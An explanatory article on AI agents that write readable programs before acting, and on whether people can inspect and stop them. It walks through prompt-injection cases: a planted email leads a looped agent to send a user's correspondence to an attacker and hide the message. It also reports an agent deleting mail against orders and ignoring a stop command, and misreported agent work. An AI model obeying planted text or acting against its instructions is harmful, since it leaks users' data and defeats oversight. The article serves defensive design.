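# Human-readable programs as a way to see what AI agents execute

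## What does it mean for an agent to run a readable program?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can send email, delete files or change a calendar. Most agents choose one action at a time, after seeing the result of the previous one. Some first write the whole procedure as a short program, which other software then runs. A person who can read the program may be able to see what the agent is about to do and reject it before it runs.

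A language model is a system trained on a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues. By itself it can only produce text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and slots for arguments, and adds ordinary software that scans the model's output for requests in a set form and runs them. Each request is a tool call, such as `fetch_mail` with no arguments or `send_email` with an address and a body. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop.

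In the loop that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes, the software assembles a context before each turn from standing instructions, the task, and a memory of earlier tool calls and their outputs. The model then either requests a tool or gives a final answer. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the memory and starts the next turn. At each turn the model usually writes some "reasoning" before the action, and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) points out that both are predictions of what text is likely to come next.

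The trace is the record of what ran. When an agent works in a loop, the trace grows by one line per turn, so nobody can read it in advance. Many products therefore add permission prompts, which ask the user to approve one action before it runs.

An agent program is a text, written by the model, that sets out several operations and their order. The interpreter, which carries out the program, is usually conventional software, though in some designs it is itself a language model. Inspection means that a person reads the program in order to approve, change or reject it. Agent programs fall between two extremes described in *LLM-as-Code* (2026). At one extreme, a hard-coded program runs exactly what its author wrote. At the other, an agent steered by a model can do anything and guarantees nothing, because every step depends on a sampled output (one drawn partly at random from the likely continuations).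 With an agent program, the sampling that affects the order of actions happens once, at the start, and produces a text that a person can inspect.

### One request, handled twice

Erik Meijer is a computer scientist who designed programming languages at Microsoft and later worked at Meta. In an example from his *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), a user named Michelle asks her agent to fetch and summarise her emails. The agent has two tools, `fetch_mail` and `send_email`.

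When the agent runs the task as a loop, the model first calls `fetch_mail`, which puts the inbox in its context. One message is from an attacker, who addresses the assistant directly. The attacker claims that compliance rules require an external backup of the mailbox, asks the assistant to send a summary to an outside address, and tells it not to ask for confirmation or mention the message. This is a prompt injection, a planted text that exploits current models' inability to reliably tell instructions from data. On the next turn, the model calls `send_email` and sends the attacker a digest of Michelle's correspondence about funding rounds and securities rules. It then writes Michelle her summary and leaves out the attacker's message.

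When Michelle made her request, she could have known only which tools the agent had. Whether `send_email` would run, and with what address and text, depended on what the model chose after reading the inbox. A permission prompt would have shown her the message just before it was sent, which would have protected her if she read it. Meijer likens such prompts to cookie banners and expects users to click "Allow" without reading. A log would have shown her the leak only after it happened.

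In the second version the model has to write the procedure before it has seen any mail. Meijer's program is in JSON, a bracketed data format, with a sentence of description beside each step. Stripped down, it comes to this:

```
emails  = fetch_mail()
summary = summarize_emails(emails)
return summary
```

When the interpreter runs the first line, the attacker's message arrives as before. But no model is choosing the next action now, so the message has no such choice to influence. The interpreter passes it as data to `summarize_emails`, a tool that calls a language model and gets text back. In Meijer's sample output, the message appears in Michelle's summary, marked as suspicious.

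Before anything runs, Michelle can see that the agent will read her mail, summarise it and give her the result. She can also see that it will send nothing, because `send_email` does not appear in the program. She could not have learned the second fact from the loop, and it is more useful to her than the first.

She still cannot know what the summary will contain. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit with a similar three-line program, which reads today's calendar, has a language model format it, and emails the result to the user's boss. The actions, their order and the boss's address are all fixed and visible, but an injection hidden in a calendar entry can still change the body of the email. Some requests leave the recipients open as well. If the user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators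 about a holiday, the program has to compile a list of them from the mailbox when it runs. A reader can tell beforehand that it will message everyone on the list, but not who they will be.

An agent that writes its program before running it also loses some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the loss is small for email, where the choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers have written. They think it is larger for an assistant that works on files, since the right command may depend on the result of the previous one.

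Many agents display a plan before they start. The plan can look just like a program, but it works as one only if something enforces it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on web browsing, software repair and simulated household tasks. The models wrote plans, and an ordinary agent loop then received each plan as part of its context. The declared steps took place in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. For plans of more than ten steps, no combination of model and task averaged above a third. The scoring was also lenient because it allowed undeclared actions between the declared ones, and those are the actions Michelle has to worry about. A user who approves a plan that is only in the model's context is therefore approving a prediction of what the agent will do. When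 software enforced the plan, the design guaranteed the order of the steps.

### The program, the trace and the stated reasons

A program shows what may happen, including branches that a given run never takes, while a trace records what did happen, with the actual addresses and file names filled in. The trace is therefore better evidence for an investigation, but the program is more useful for deciding whether to refuse a run. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose companion report collects emerging practice in managing the risks of agents, makes a related distinction between auditability, meaning that someone can reconstruct an agent's actions, and legibility, meaning that people can understand them. A complete log of tool calls may make an agent's actions auditable without making them legible, and it comes too late to prevent the first bad action.

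Agents also produce explanations, such as the "reasoning" before an action or an answer when the user asks why. These are the easiest of an agent's texts to read but the least binding, because nothing forces the next tool call to agree with them. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* cites research at Anthropic which found that written reasoning does not always match what drove a model's output.

An accident in February 2026 suggests how unreliable such an explanation can be. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email account. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the instruction was apparently lost when the agent condensed the large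 volume of mail to fit the model's context window, and the agent began deleting messages. When asked afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had violated it. If the instruction had been lost, that answer was plausible but misstated the cause. Yue's rule existed only as text in the context, with the same standing as the plans in the experiment by Oota and colleagues. Had an interpreter been running a program with no delete step, the restriction would not have depended on that text staying in the context.

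### How much a readable program is supposed to give

Meijer's two 2025 articles make the strongest case for readable programs. In the article with the email example, Meijer writes that having the model generate code instead of single tool calls makes the agent's work interpretable and auditable, "ensuring users understand exactly how decisions are made", and keeps hidden or unintended behaviour from going unnoticed. In *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI*, Meijer makes the same promise to people who have never programmed. Machines should write the code and subject experts should read it, and anyone who can manage basic Excel formulas should be able to follow Universalis, the language Meijer designed for the purpose.

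Two claims here need different evidence. The first is an engineering claim that the text is complete, so the agent takes no action that isn't in it. The email example shows how this can be true. The second is that users who read the text will understand it and notice what is wrong. This is a claim about people, and Meijer supports it with worked examples but no test on readers. The phrase "how decisions are made" also claims more than the example shows, because Michelle can read in the three lines what will happen, but not why the model wrote those lines and no others.

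Meijer ultimately relies on an automatic check, rather than Michelle's reading, to keep the agent safe. In a later example in the same article, an attacker plants an instruction in the description of the mail-fetching tool, which the model sees before it writes anything. The resulting program contains an extra step that emails the summary to an outsider. The plain-English version shown to the user openly includes this step, described as being for compliance purposes. Without the check, the mail would leak unless Michelle read that sentence and found it odd, but the check rejects the program before it runs.

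### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person overseeing an AI system actually reduces risk. (They say "effective" and treat "meaningful" as a synonym.) Their answer is that the person needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, including the ability to keep paying attention, and the intention to do the job. For someone inspecting an agent program, these requirements come down to four conditions:

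1. The text shown is what runs.
2. Someone reads it.
3. The reader recognises a fault if there is one.
4. The reader can stop the program in time.

The first condition, faithfulness, can fail in the display, if Michelle reads an English rendering while the interpreter works from something else, or in the interpreter, if it departs from the text. Older security tools had the same weakness. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) cites a demonstration in which malicious web servers made browsers show the padlock icon when the connection was not secure. A careful user who checked for the padlock was then worse off than one who knew not to trust it.

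Even a clearly worded program protects nobody if nobody reads it, and that failure is easy to miss. Cranor reports an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to secure websites never looked for the padlock, and also describes habituation, in which a signal has less effect as people get used to it.

Recognizing what a program will do takes more than following its words. In another of Meijer's examples, a user wants to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The model writes a program with a single deletion step. The step's description names those two files, but its argument is `*.txt`, the pattern for every text file. A user who reads only the description sees what they asked for. To object, they have to read the argument, know what the asterisk does, and remember that the folder holds other text files.

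A user can stop a program in time if it is awaiting approval, since nothing happens until they agree. Once it is running, they no longer have that guarantee. Yue saw her mail disappearing and told the agent to stop, but it continued. SmarterArticles quotes her saying that she had to run to the agent's computer because she could not halt it from her phone. She met the second and third conditions but not the fourth. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does not work a "pseudo-option" and hold that a mere observer is not an effective overseer. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, Singapore's regulator studied OpenClaw and then recommended that kill switches run on a separate layer that the agent cannot tamper with.

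All four conditions have to hold at once, so the failure of any one defeats the inspection. Suppose that an agent is about to do something harmful. Write F for a faithful text, R for its being read, D for the fault's being detected and S for a stop in time. The chance that inspection prevents the harm is

P(F) × P(R given F) × P(D given F and R) × P(S given F, R and D).

With every factor at 0.9 the product is about 0.66, and a third of the harmful programs get through.

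The "givens" matter because the conditions are not independent. Suppose half of all users read 90% of programs and recognise 80% of the faults they are shown, while the other half read 10% and recognise 20%. Inspection then catches 37% of faults, because the people who read are mostly the ones who can recognise a fault. Multiplying the average reading rate by the average recognition rate, both 50%, would give only 25%. If the two groups swap reading rates, so that the users who are better at recognising faults seldom read, the averages stay the same but inspection catches only 13%. The second case is plausible. Cranor warns that experts may second-guess security warnings and wrongly conclude that the risk is small.

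The same circumstance can also affect several factors at once. An attacker who can falsify the display will choose a text that looks harmless. Over a long working session, people may read less and recognize less of what they read. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Multiplying the reading rate of tired people at work by a detection rate measured on fresh, attentive volunteers therefore gives the wrong result.

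## How do agents that write readable programs work?

Michelle could rely on her three-line email program because the model wrote all of it before reading her mail, and software then ran only those lines. Many agents that write programs lack one of these features. Some write a few lines, look at the result and write a few more. Others give the finished program to a language model to carry out. The languages range from English sentences with formulas in them to ordinary JavaScript, so who can read the programs varies too.

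### Universalis: formulas inside sentences

Many software engineers spend their careers building tools that make other employees more productive. In *From AI Software Engineers to AI Knowledge Workers*, Meijer (2024) proposed using AI to let those employees create their own automations without relying on engineers. His system, Automind, has a language model write programs in a language called Universalis and then executes them. Because people don't have to write the programs, Meijer could design Universalis entirely for reading.

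Meijer introduces it with a question about Alice, who buys a kilo of apples at one price and sells it at another. What is her profit or loss in percent? Slightly reworded, Automind's answer is:

```
The apples cost $[@B] and sold for $[@S], so Alice's profit
was $[@D is (@S-@B)], or [@P is (@D/@B)*100]% of the cost.
```

The code is in square brackets, and the rest of the text explains it. Names with an @ are variables, and `is` evaluates the expression on its right and stores the result in the variable on its left. If the user sets B to 10 and S to 17, then D = 17 − 10 = 7 and P = (7/10) × 100 = 70, so Alice made $7, or 70%. The user can switch between formulas and values, as in a spreadsheet, to check both the method and the arithmetic.

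Only the parts in brackets change with the data. If Alice sells the apples for $7, the program reports a profit of −$3, because the word "profit" is part of the fixed text. Meijer's printed formula for the percentage also has an extra closing bracket. A conventional interpreter would reject the formula, but a reader could easily miss the error.

A program can also include conditions that must hold before it runs (pre-conditions) or afterwards (post-conditions). In the apples example, the pre-condition `[@B>0]` prevents a division by zero by showing an error message if the user enters 0 as the purchase price. Excel has the same feature, called data validation. Conditions use the same language as the rest of the program, and each comes with a sentence explaining it. The user can write them or let Automind generate them. If Automind generates them, it produces both the program and the test that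 the program has to pass, so a single misunderstanding of the request may end up in both.

In a longer example, a user named Erik holds some bitcoin and wants to buy a certain number of Microsoft shares if the bitcoin covers the cost. The program looks up the date and both prices, works out the two totals and compares them. The possible outcomes appear as a checklist with a sentence for each. Before the program runs, Erik has to consider both outcomes, because which one applies depends on prices the program hasn't fetched yet. After the run, the interface crosses out the outcome that did not apply but leaves it legible.

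Universalis has no explicit loops, which Meijer considers a distraction for people without a programming background. When a program gives a list of files to an operation that works on one file, Automind applies the operation to each file, much as Excel can apply one formula to a whole column. Converting a folder to PDF takes two steps, one to list the files and one to convert them (though the variable names in the printed version do not match). The drawback is that a step looks the same whether it touches one file or ten thousand.

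Meijer kept the rest of the language small too. Apart from sequences, branches and lists, it mainly offers queries, which filter, group and count data. A programmer could count the customers in Palo Alto with one line of SQL, the standard database language. The Universalis version is longer, and Meijer accepts this because the user only has to read it.

Automind stores a program as a JSON list of comments and expressions, which it can display as readable sentences. Meijer describes language models as Automind's "virtual machine", the layer that carries out instructions, although Automind translates queries into Kotlin, a conventional programming language.

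### A list of steps that software runs

The email example uses a plainer format, which Meijer calls a structured workflow. Each step has a name, a tool with its arguments, a label for the result, the name of the next step and usually a description in English. A simple interpreter runs the tool, saves the result under its label, fills in that result wherever a later step uses the label, and continues until it reaches a step that returns a value. In Michelle's program, for example, the interpreter fills in her inbox where the summarising step uses the label `emails_fetched`.

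In Meijer's examples, each step has at most one possible next step, so a task that should proceed differently depending on what the mail contains would need a richer format.

Few users would want to read JSON, so the system can present the same list as a paragraph. In it, the system tells Michelle that it will first retrieve her emails using `[fetch_emails(@emails_fetched)]`, then summarise them and return the result. Programmers could see the same steps as code. Meijer's printed paragraph also mentions formatting the summary, which no step in the list does. This is harmless here, but it means the paragraph is not a mechanical copy of the steps.

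Meijer acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how an agent's answers change when it has to write the whole workflow first, but points to strong indications that "thinking in code" helps a model reason. Earlier research supports part of this, though it concerned agents that wrote their code in pieces.

### General-purpose code as the agent's action

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design called CodeAct. At each turn of the usual loop, the model writes Python code instead of a single tool call. The Python interpreter runs the code and returns the output or an error message, and the model decides what to write next. One piece of code can call several tools, store their results, and repeat an operation for every item in a list, which would otherwise take one turn per item.

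To compare the formats, Wang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks that typically need several tools, in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing. They gave 17 language models up to ten turns for each task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of the tasks with Python, against 54% with plain-text tool calls and 52% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with Python. Python had the highest success rate, or tied for it, for 12 of the 17 models. Claude Instant, however, solved 32% with JSON and only 21% with Python, and many of the weaker models solved almost nothing in any format. These models are all old now, but what companies later reported fits the basic finding that capable models handle several tools better through code.

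CodeAct's success does not settle Meijer's question, because some of it may come from the agent's freedom to correct itself after every result, which Michelle's agent gives up. That freedom also makes the code harder to approve in advance, since a person who approved the code for one turn would not yet have seen the code for the next. Wang and colleagues call the code "interpretable", but they measured whether the agents solved the tasks and in how many turns, not whether anyone could follow the code.

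Companies began to sell the idea in 2025. *Code Mode*, a September post by Varda and Pai for the internet company Cloudflare, describes a way to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to offer tools to agents. Normally the model receives a description of every tool. Code Mode turns those descriptions into functions in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and gives the model a single tool that runs code. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can call those functions but can't access the internet. Whatever the code prints goes back to the model.

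Varda and Pai argue that this improves performance and lowers cost. Models have trained on code from millions of real projects but only on contrived examples of tool calls. In an ordinary loop, the model also has to process one tool's output just to copy it into the next call. This wastes time and tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with what it calls programmatic tool calling. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* illustrates it with a manager who asks which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget last quarter. An ordinary agent would fetch each person's expenses separately, take more than 2,000 lines into its context, and add them up itself. Claude can instead write a script, which in simplified form looks like this:

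```
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    spent = sum(e["amount"] for e in get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3"))
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        print(person["name"], spent, limit)
```

The script runs in a sandbox and pauses whenever it calls a tool. The developer's application supplies the result, and the script continues. Claude receives only what the script prints at the end, which in this case is two or three names. Anthropic found that this reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297.

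A Python programmer could follow the script in a minute. It adds up everything that `get_expenses` returns and compares the sum with the travel limit. That is correct if the tool returns only travel expenses, but a reader cannot tell from the script whether it does.

Developers adopt the technique for its savings, so they have little reason to use it where it saves nothing. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports about 38% fewer billed input tokens on a test with 75 tools. But costs rose by about 8% on a customer-service test where each turn needed only one or two calls. Anthropic also says the technique is a poor fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls.

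Carey's 2026 post, also called *Code Mode*, applies the idea to all of Cloudflare's more than 2,500 operations. Describing them all to a model would take 1.17 million tokens, while Code Mode uses about 1,000. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches Code Mode MCP Server to Optimize Token Usage* (2026) also focuses on token usage. In Carey's worked example, a user asks the agent to protect a website from attacks that flood it with traffic. The agent writes one short program to search for relevant operations, another to look up their details, a third to list the existing rules and a fourth to fetch their settings. It could not have written the later programs before seeing what the earlier ones returned, so there is no single plan to read, although Carey calls the code a "compact plan".

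OpenAI offers a version in JavaScript, which Daniel Vaughan's *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026) described in July as part of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends programs for gathering, filtering and combining information. For actions that change something or need approval, it recommends single tool calls by default, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". This is sensible if an application already asks for permission at each call. But it removes the main benefit Michelle got from her program. She could no longer rule out an email because `send_email` was missing from the text, since the model could still request it directly after the program finished.

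### Who gets to see the code

Both OpenAI and Anthropic deliver the code to the developer's application, which can display it or ignore it, so the product's users may never learn that the agent wrote a program. With Anthropic's version, the application receives the code together with the first tool request, when the script has already started and is waiting for a result. A developer could use that pause to ask a person for approval, but the call times out after about four minutes.

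According to Cloudflare's *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* (2026), a program now pauses when it reaches an action that needs approval and continues once the user agrees. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that the system stops the program and records the pending action. After approval, it runs the same code again from the top, using saved results for the calls it has already made, and then carries out the approved action. The application can prompt the user with the pending operation and its arguments, so the user may see one line of the program without the lines around it. If the user refuses, the program ends, but the actions it took before the pause remain in place unless the application separately reverses them.

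Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes closer to showing a plan in advance. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a feature in which Claude writes a JavaScript script to coordinate many subagents, each working on part of a job. Claude Code asks the user to approve the workflow before it starts. According to a guide by Inventive HQ, it shows the planned phases and lets the user open the script before deciding.

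The motive was again performance. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* explains that a single agent may declare a long job finished after doing only part of it. A script can keep the work going. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives the example of translating Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents translated files in parallel, with two reviewers on each file, and a loop then repeated the build and tests until both succeeded. A reader of such a script could see how it divides and checks the work, but not which commands the subagents will run, because they choose their own actions.

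### Functions with declared privileges

In most of these designs, the model writes new code for each task and then throws it away. *Agent Functions*, a proposal from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, would have agents build programs from shared functions that people can review once and use many times.

A planning agent first breaks the request into tasks. Each task's definition lists its input and output types, the privileges it needs and the tests it must pass. The planner then searches a registry for a function that already does each task. If none exists, another agent writes one. Every function runs in a microVM, a small simulated computer that blocks anything outside the declared privileges.

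GitHub Next uses the example of an agent that replies to issues, the public bug reports and questions that users post about a piece of software. Anyone can write an issue, so it may contain a prompt injection. With shortened file names, the program is:

```
read-issue myrepo 75      > issue.json
sanitize-issue            < issue.json  > clean.json
issue-intent-classify     < clean.json  > triage.json
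write-issue-response      < triage.json > reply.json
comment-issue myrepo 75   < reply.json  > receipt.json
```

The sign `<` gives a command its input file, and `>` saves its output. The program fetches issue number 75, cleans the text, classifies what the user wants, drafts a reply and posts it. Readers can see from the declared privileges that only `comment-issue` has permission to change anything on GitHub. The command `write-issue-response` only produces a draft, although its name might suggest that it posts the reply.

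The agent that runs the five commands never receives the text of the issue, so an attacker cannot use that text to instruct the agent directly. An injection might still influence the classification or the draft, and so affect what the last command posts. The calendar example by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues has the same limit.

Agent Functions also differs from Meijer's workflow in what it enforces. The agent that runs the commands is a language model with a plan in its context. GitHub Next expects it to do some reasoning to connect the outputs, and to return to the planning stage if something fails. Oota and colleagues found that models often depart from plans of this kind, so the five lines do not guarantee the order of events. The user can still be sure that the agent has no other tools and that four of the five cannot write to GitHub. Agent Functions is so far only a design, and GitHub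 Next reports no trial of it.

### Procedures in structured English

Some developers want the program itself to be in English, with a language model to interpret it. People may write these programs themselves or have a model draft them, then keep them to reuse.

In OpenProse, a program is a document with headings. The "Requires" section lists what a piece of work needs before it can start, and "Ensures" lists what must be true when it is finished. According to Kent Beck's *Genie Lessons from Genie Sessions*, the system connects the pieces by matching what one ensures to what another requires. If the order matters, the program's author can add explicit steps, branches and loops. OpenProse recommends fixed structure for the order of steps, so that the model doesn't have to infer whether to run them in sequence or in parallel. It recommends free English for conditions that require judgement.

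A coding agent such as Claude Code reads the document and follows it, with no separate software to execute it. In a guest post sponsored by OpenProse, Raymond Weitekamp describes giving damaged data to a program that relied on jq, a conventional tool for processing JSON. The agent called jq, which correctly located the error. But calling jq was the model's decision, and nothing guaranteed that it would make the same decision next time. Weitekamp recommends ordinary scripts for work that must run identically every time. Each OpenProse run is meant to leave a record of its inputs, outputs and logs, which helps the user check the work afterwards.

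Playbooks is similar but mixes English with Python. A short customer-service program in the documentation has steps such as "Ask the user for their name" and "End program". Playbooks AI writes that language models execute these steps "as if they were CPUs", and that business users can read, adjust and approve them. Anyone can understand the step about asking for a name, but the reader can't tell what the agent will do if the user declines, because the model will decide that during the conversation. Agents can also write new playbooks while they are running, which a user who approved the original text will not have read.

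Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, tries to mark the boundary between fixed steps and the model's choices. Its language, Agent Script, which it released as open source in April 2026, lets a developer settle some decisions in advance and leave others to the model. Salesforce's *Agent Script* uses an agent that handles returns. In simplified notation, and with two of the examples combined, one of its actions looks like this:

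```
issue_return:
    available when return_eligible is True
    order_number  = saved_order_number
    return_reason = ...
```

The line beginning "available when" is a gate. The software offers the model this action only after an earlier lookup has marked the order as eligible. The order number comes from a stored variable, and the three dots mean the model fills in the reason from the conversation. A compiler turns the script into a fixed map of possible steps before any customer arrives, and developers can test the gates without calling a model.

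Salesforce shows three versions of this agent, from tightly scripted to mostly free. In the freest one, three dots replace the order number too, both when the agent looks up an order and when it issues the return. Salesforce writes that the agent still cannot issue a return before establishing eligibility. But the gate records only that some order was eligible, so the model could look up one order and return another unless `Issue_Return` makes its own check. Each line looks reasonable alone, so a reader would notice the gap only by tracing where both order numbers come from.

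The likely readers of an Agent Script are the company's developers and compliance staff, who can review it once before it serves many customers. They can read the language's specification and the compiler's source code, but Salesforce has not published the software that runs the compiled result.

### The designs compared

| Design | Language | Is the whole program written before the run? | What carries it out |
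|---|---|---|---|
| Universalis | English with formulas | Yes | Automind, using language models |
| Meijer's workflow | JSON, shown as prose | Yes | Conventional software |
| CodeAct | Python | No, one piece per turn | Python interpreter |
| Programmatic tool calling and Code Mode | Python, JavaScript or TypeScript | Often only for one stage of the task | Conventional software in a sandbox |
| Dynamic workflows in Claude Code | JavaScript | The division of work is, but the subagents' actions are not | Conventional software that starts subagents |
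| Agent Functions (proposal) | Commands that call typed functions | Yes, but the agent may replan after a failure | A language model, with privileges enforced by microVMs |
| OpenProse and Playbooks | Structured English, with some code | Usually, with some decisions left open | A language model, plus conventional tools |
| Agent Script | Script with gates and English instructions | Yes, with some decisions left open | Salesforce's software, with a model choosing among permitted actions |

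## Is the program on the screen the one that runs?

Michelle's conclusion that her agent would send no email holds only if the program she read is faithful, meaning that it determines what the interpreter does. Meijer's promise that users will understand "exactly" what their agent does depends on this too.

Several components are involved in getting from a sentence on a screen to a changed file. The display turns the stored program into readable text, the interpreter runs the program, tools do the work, and incoming data determines which branches run. The text may specify exactly which tools will run but not their exact arguments. Even when it specifies both, the reader may not know what the tools do.

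### A description in place of the code

Many products show people a summary because it is shorter than the code. Programmers have the most experience with such summaries. When a coding agent finishes a job, it usually opens a pull request (a proposed change to shared software) and writes the description itself. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. It scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. About 1.7% of the descriptions were badly wrong by this measure, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true share may be higher, because in a hand-checked sample the score identified only 55% of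 the descriptions that people had judged misaligned.

Among 432 descriptions that the annotators considered at least partly misaligned, 45% included changes the agent had not made, and 22% left out significant changes it had made. Omissions are more dangerous for someone deciding whether to approve an action. These descriptions concern finished work, so the percentages may not apply to summaries of programs that have yet to run. But in both cases, the model writes the summary separately from the code, and nothing ensures that the two match.

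Universalis puts each sentence next to its formula, which makes a mismatch easier to spot but doesn't prevent one. In the program that helps Erik decide whether to buy Microsoft shares, the sentence refers to their current price, but the formula uses a field named "close". The data service determines whether the two are the same during trading hours. The same fault had worse consequences in the deletion step, where the description named two files but the argument was `*.txt`.

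There can also be a hidden translation between the program on the screen and the one that runs. Meijer gives an example in which a user selects players for a football team, and prints a rough SQL equivalent of the query alongside the Kotlin code that Automind runs. Both versions group the players by position and apply the same limits on average score and games played, but only the SQL excludes anyone aged 18 or under. This is probably a mistake made in preparing the article, and it doesn't show how often Automind mistranslates. Still, Meijer suggests that users can ask for the SQL to understand a query better, and anyone who relied on it here would have approved an age limit that the computer does not apply.

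### Three names for one folder

Meijer's file-conversion program shows how easily a reader can repair a faulty text without noticing. With the sentences shortened and the variables as printed, it is:

```
Request:  convert everything in [@dir] to PDF
Step 1:   list the files in [@src]    [listFiles(@directory, @files)]
Step 2:   convert each of [@files]    [toPdf(@files, @dst)]
```

The program calls the folder `@dir` in the request, `@src` in the sentence and `@directory` in the formula. It still reads smoothly to a person, who connects the three because each could plausibly name a folder, but a conventional interpreter treats them as unrelated variables. The user's choice of folder is stored in `@dir`, while `listFiles` looks in `@directory`, which has no value.

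The stray names probably come from the tool definitions. Meijer defines `listFiles` with a slot named `@directory`, and `toPdf` with slots named `@src` and `@dst`, where `@src` stands for a single file, not a folder.

No line gives `@dst` a value either, though this may not be an error. In Meijer's language, a tool can store its result in a variable named in the call, as `listFiles` does with `@files`. If `toPdf` does the same, `@dst` will hold the converted files, and the tool determines where they are saved. If `@dst` is a destination that the user should have chosen, the program is missing a second value. The program looks the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell where the PDFs will go or whether they will overwrite anything.

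What happens next depends on the interpreter. *Virtual Machinations* (Meijer, 2024) describes an earlier version of the language in which every input must have a value before a tool can run. Under that rule, the program would stop at step 1 without touching any files, which is the best available outcome. But if `@directory` still held a folder from an earlier task, the same interpreter would convert the wrong files and report no error.

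A language model acting as the interpreter would probably treat the three names as one, as the human reader did. The user would get the right PDFs, but only because the model guessed correctly, since the text does not specify whether the names mean the same thing. The same model may also "correct" a line in another program that the author meant literally.

A strict interpreter's main advantage is that it refuses to run an invalid program. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov (2026) gave open-source coding models a program and the formal rules of its language, and asked whether the program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. The models relied on patterns from their training instead of applying the rules systematically, and did worse as the programs became more complex.

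### A language model as the interpreter

Some designers want a model to be the interpreter. *LLM as a Virtual Machine*, AI Tinkerers' notice for a talk about OpenProse, argues that a model that reads a sufficiently detailed description of a machine will simulate that machine, and that "simulation with sufficient fidelity is implementation". This is a reasonable definition, but it leaves open how faithfully models simulate.

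In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models programs in a small version of C, together with formal rules for every operation, and asked for the final values of the variables. On short programs adapted from human code, typically about 19 lines, the three best models were right 99% to 100% of the time. On randomly generated programs of about 800 lines with deep nesting, the two best were right 51% to 69% of the time.

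Then the researchers changed the rules, so that a plus sign meant subtraction, "less than" meant "greater than", and so on. On the short programs, one DeepSeek model's score fell from 95% to 3% and GPT-5-mini's fell from 100% to 79%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. The DeepSeek model still scored 77% when the researchers replaced the usual symbols with unfamiliar ones, so it was much better at learning a new rule than at setting aside an old one.

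They also asked for a complete record of every rule applied and every intermediate value. No model got more than 35% of these records entirely right, even for the short programs. This is a strict test, since one wrong entry makes the whole record count as wrong even if the final answer is correct. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested. But the mistake with the plus sign could matter in office work, where procedures often give ordinary words a special meaning. If a company defines a "new customer" as anyone who has not ordered for two years, a model that uses the usual meaning will run a different procedure from the one on the screen.

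Models can also change the data. In Meijer's example, a weather tool returns a temperature of 10,000°F for Palo Alto, and the model changes this implausible figure to 100°F in its answer to the user. The program contains no instruction to do this. Meijer's remedy is to keep values away from the model. The interpreter stores the tool's result under a name such as `@weatherPaloAlto`, the model writes only the name in its answer, and the interpreter fills in the value for the user. The user then sees 10,000°F and can tell that the tool is broken.

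### Procedures that models follow and procedures that software enforces

Banks, clinics and warehouses already have written operating procedures, but an agent given these as they are may misapply them. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, illustrate this with a procedure for referring patients. Patients qualify for complex care if they have a high risk score or have recently needed acute treatment. A model may treat this "or" as "and" and reject a patient who qualifies. It may also base its decision on the doctor's request for a different programme and overlook the record of a recent heart-failure episode.

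Xu and colleagues built a compiler that translates such a text into a program. An ordinary Python script controls the order of the steps, and a model does the work inside each step, seeing only the information that step needs. On a set of 25 medical cases, agents that followed the original text got 16% of cases right in all ten attempts, compared with about 72% for the compiled version. Across 488 cases from 11 fields, the average success rate rose from 46–62%, depending on the model, to 82–85%.

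Compiling the English procedure into a program makes execution more predictable, but a language model does the translation and can introduce errors. In one case, the original procedure accepted referrals only from certain people, while the compiled draft checked only that a referral existed. The system caught this by simulating both versions on invented cases and comparing the results. Without its checks on the translation, success was 16 percentage points lower. Someone who approved the English text would have approved a restriction that the draft program lacked, so the compiled version is the one to inspect.

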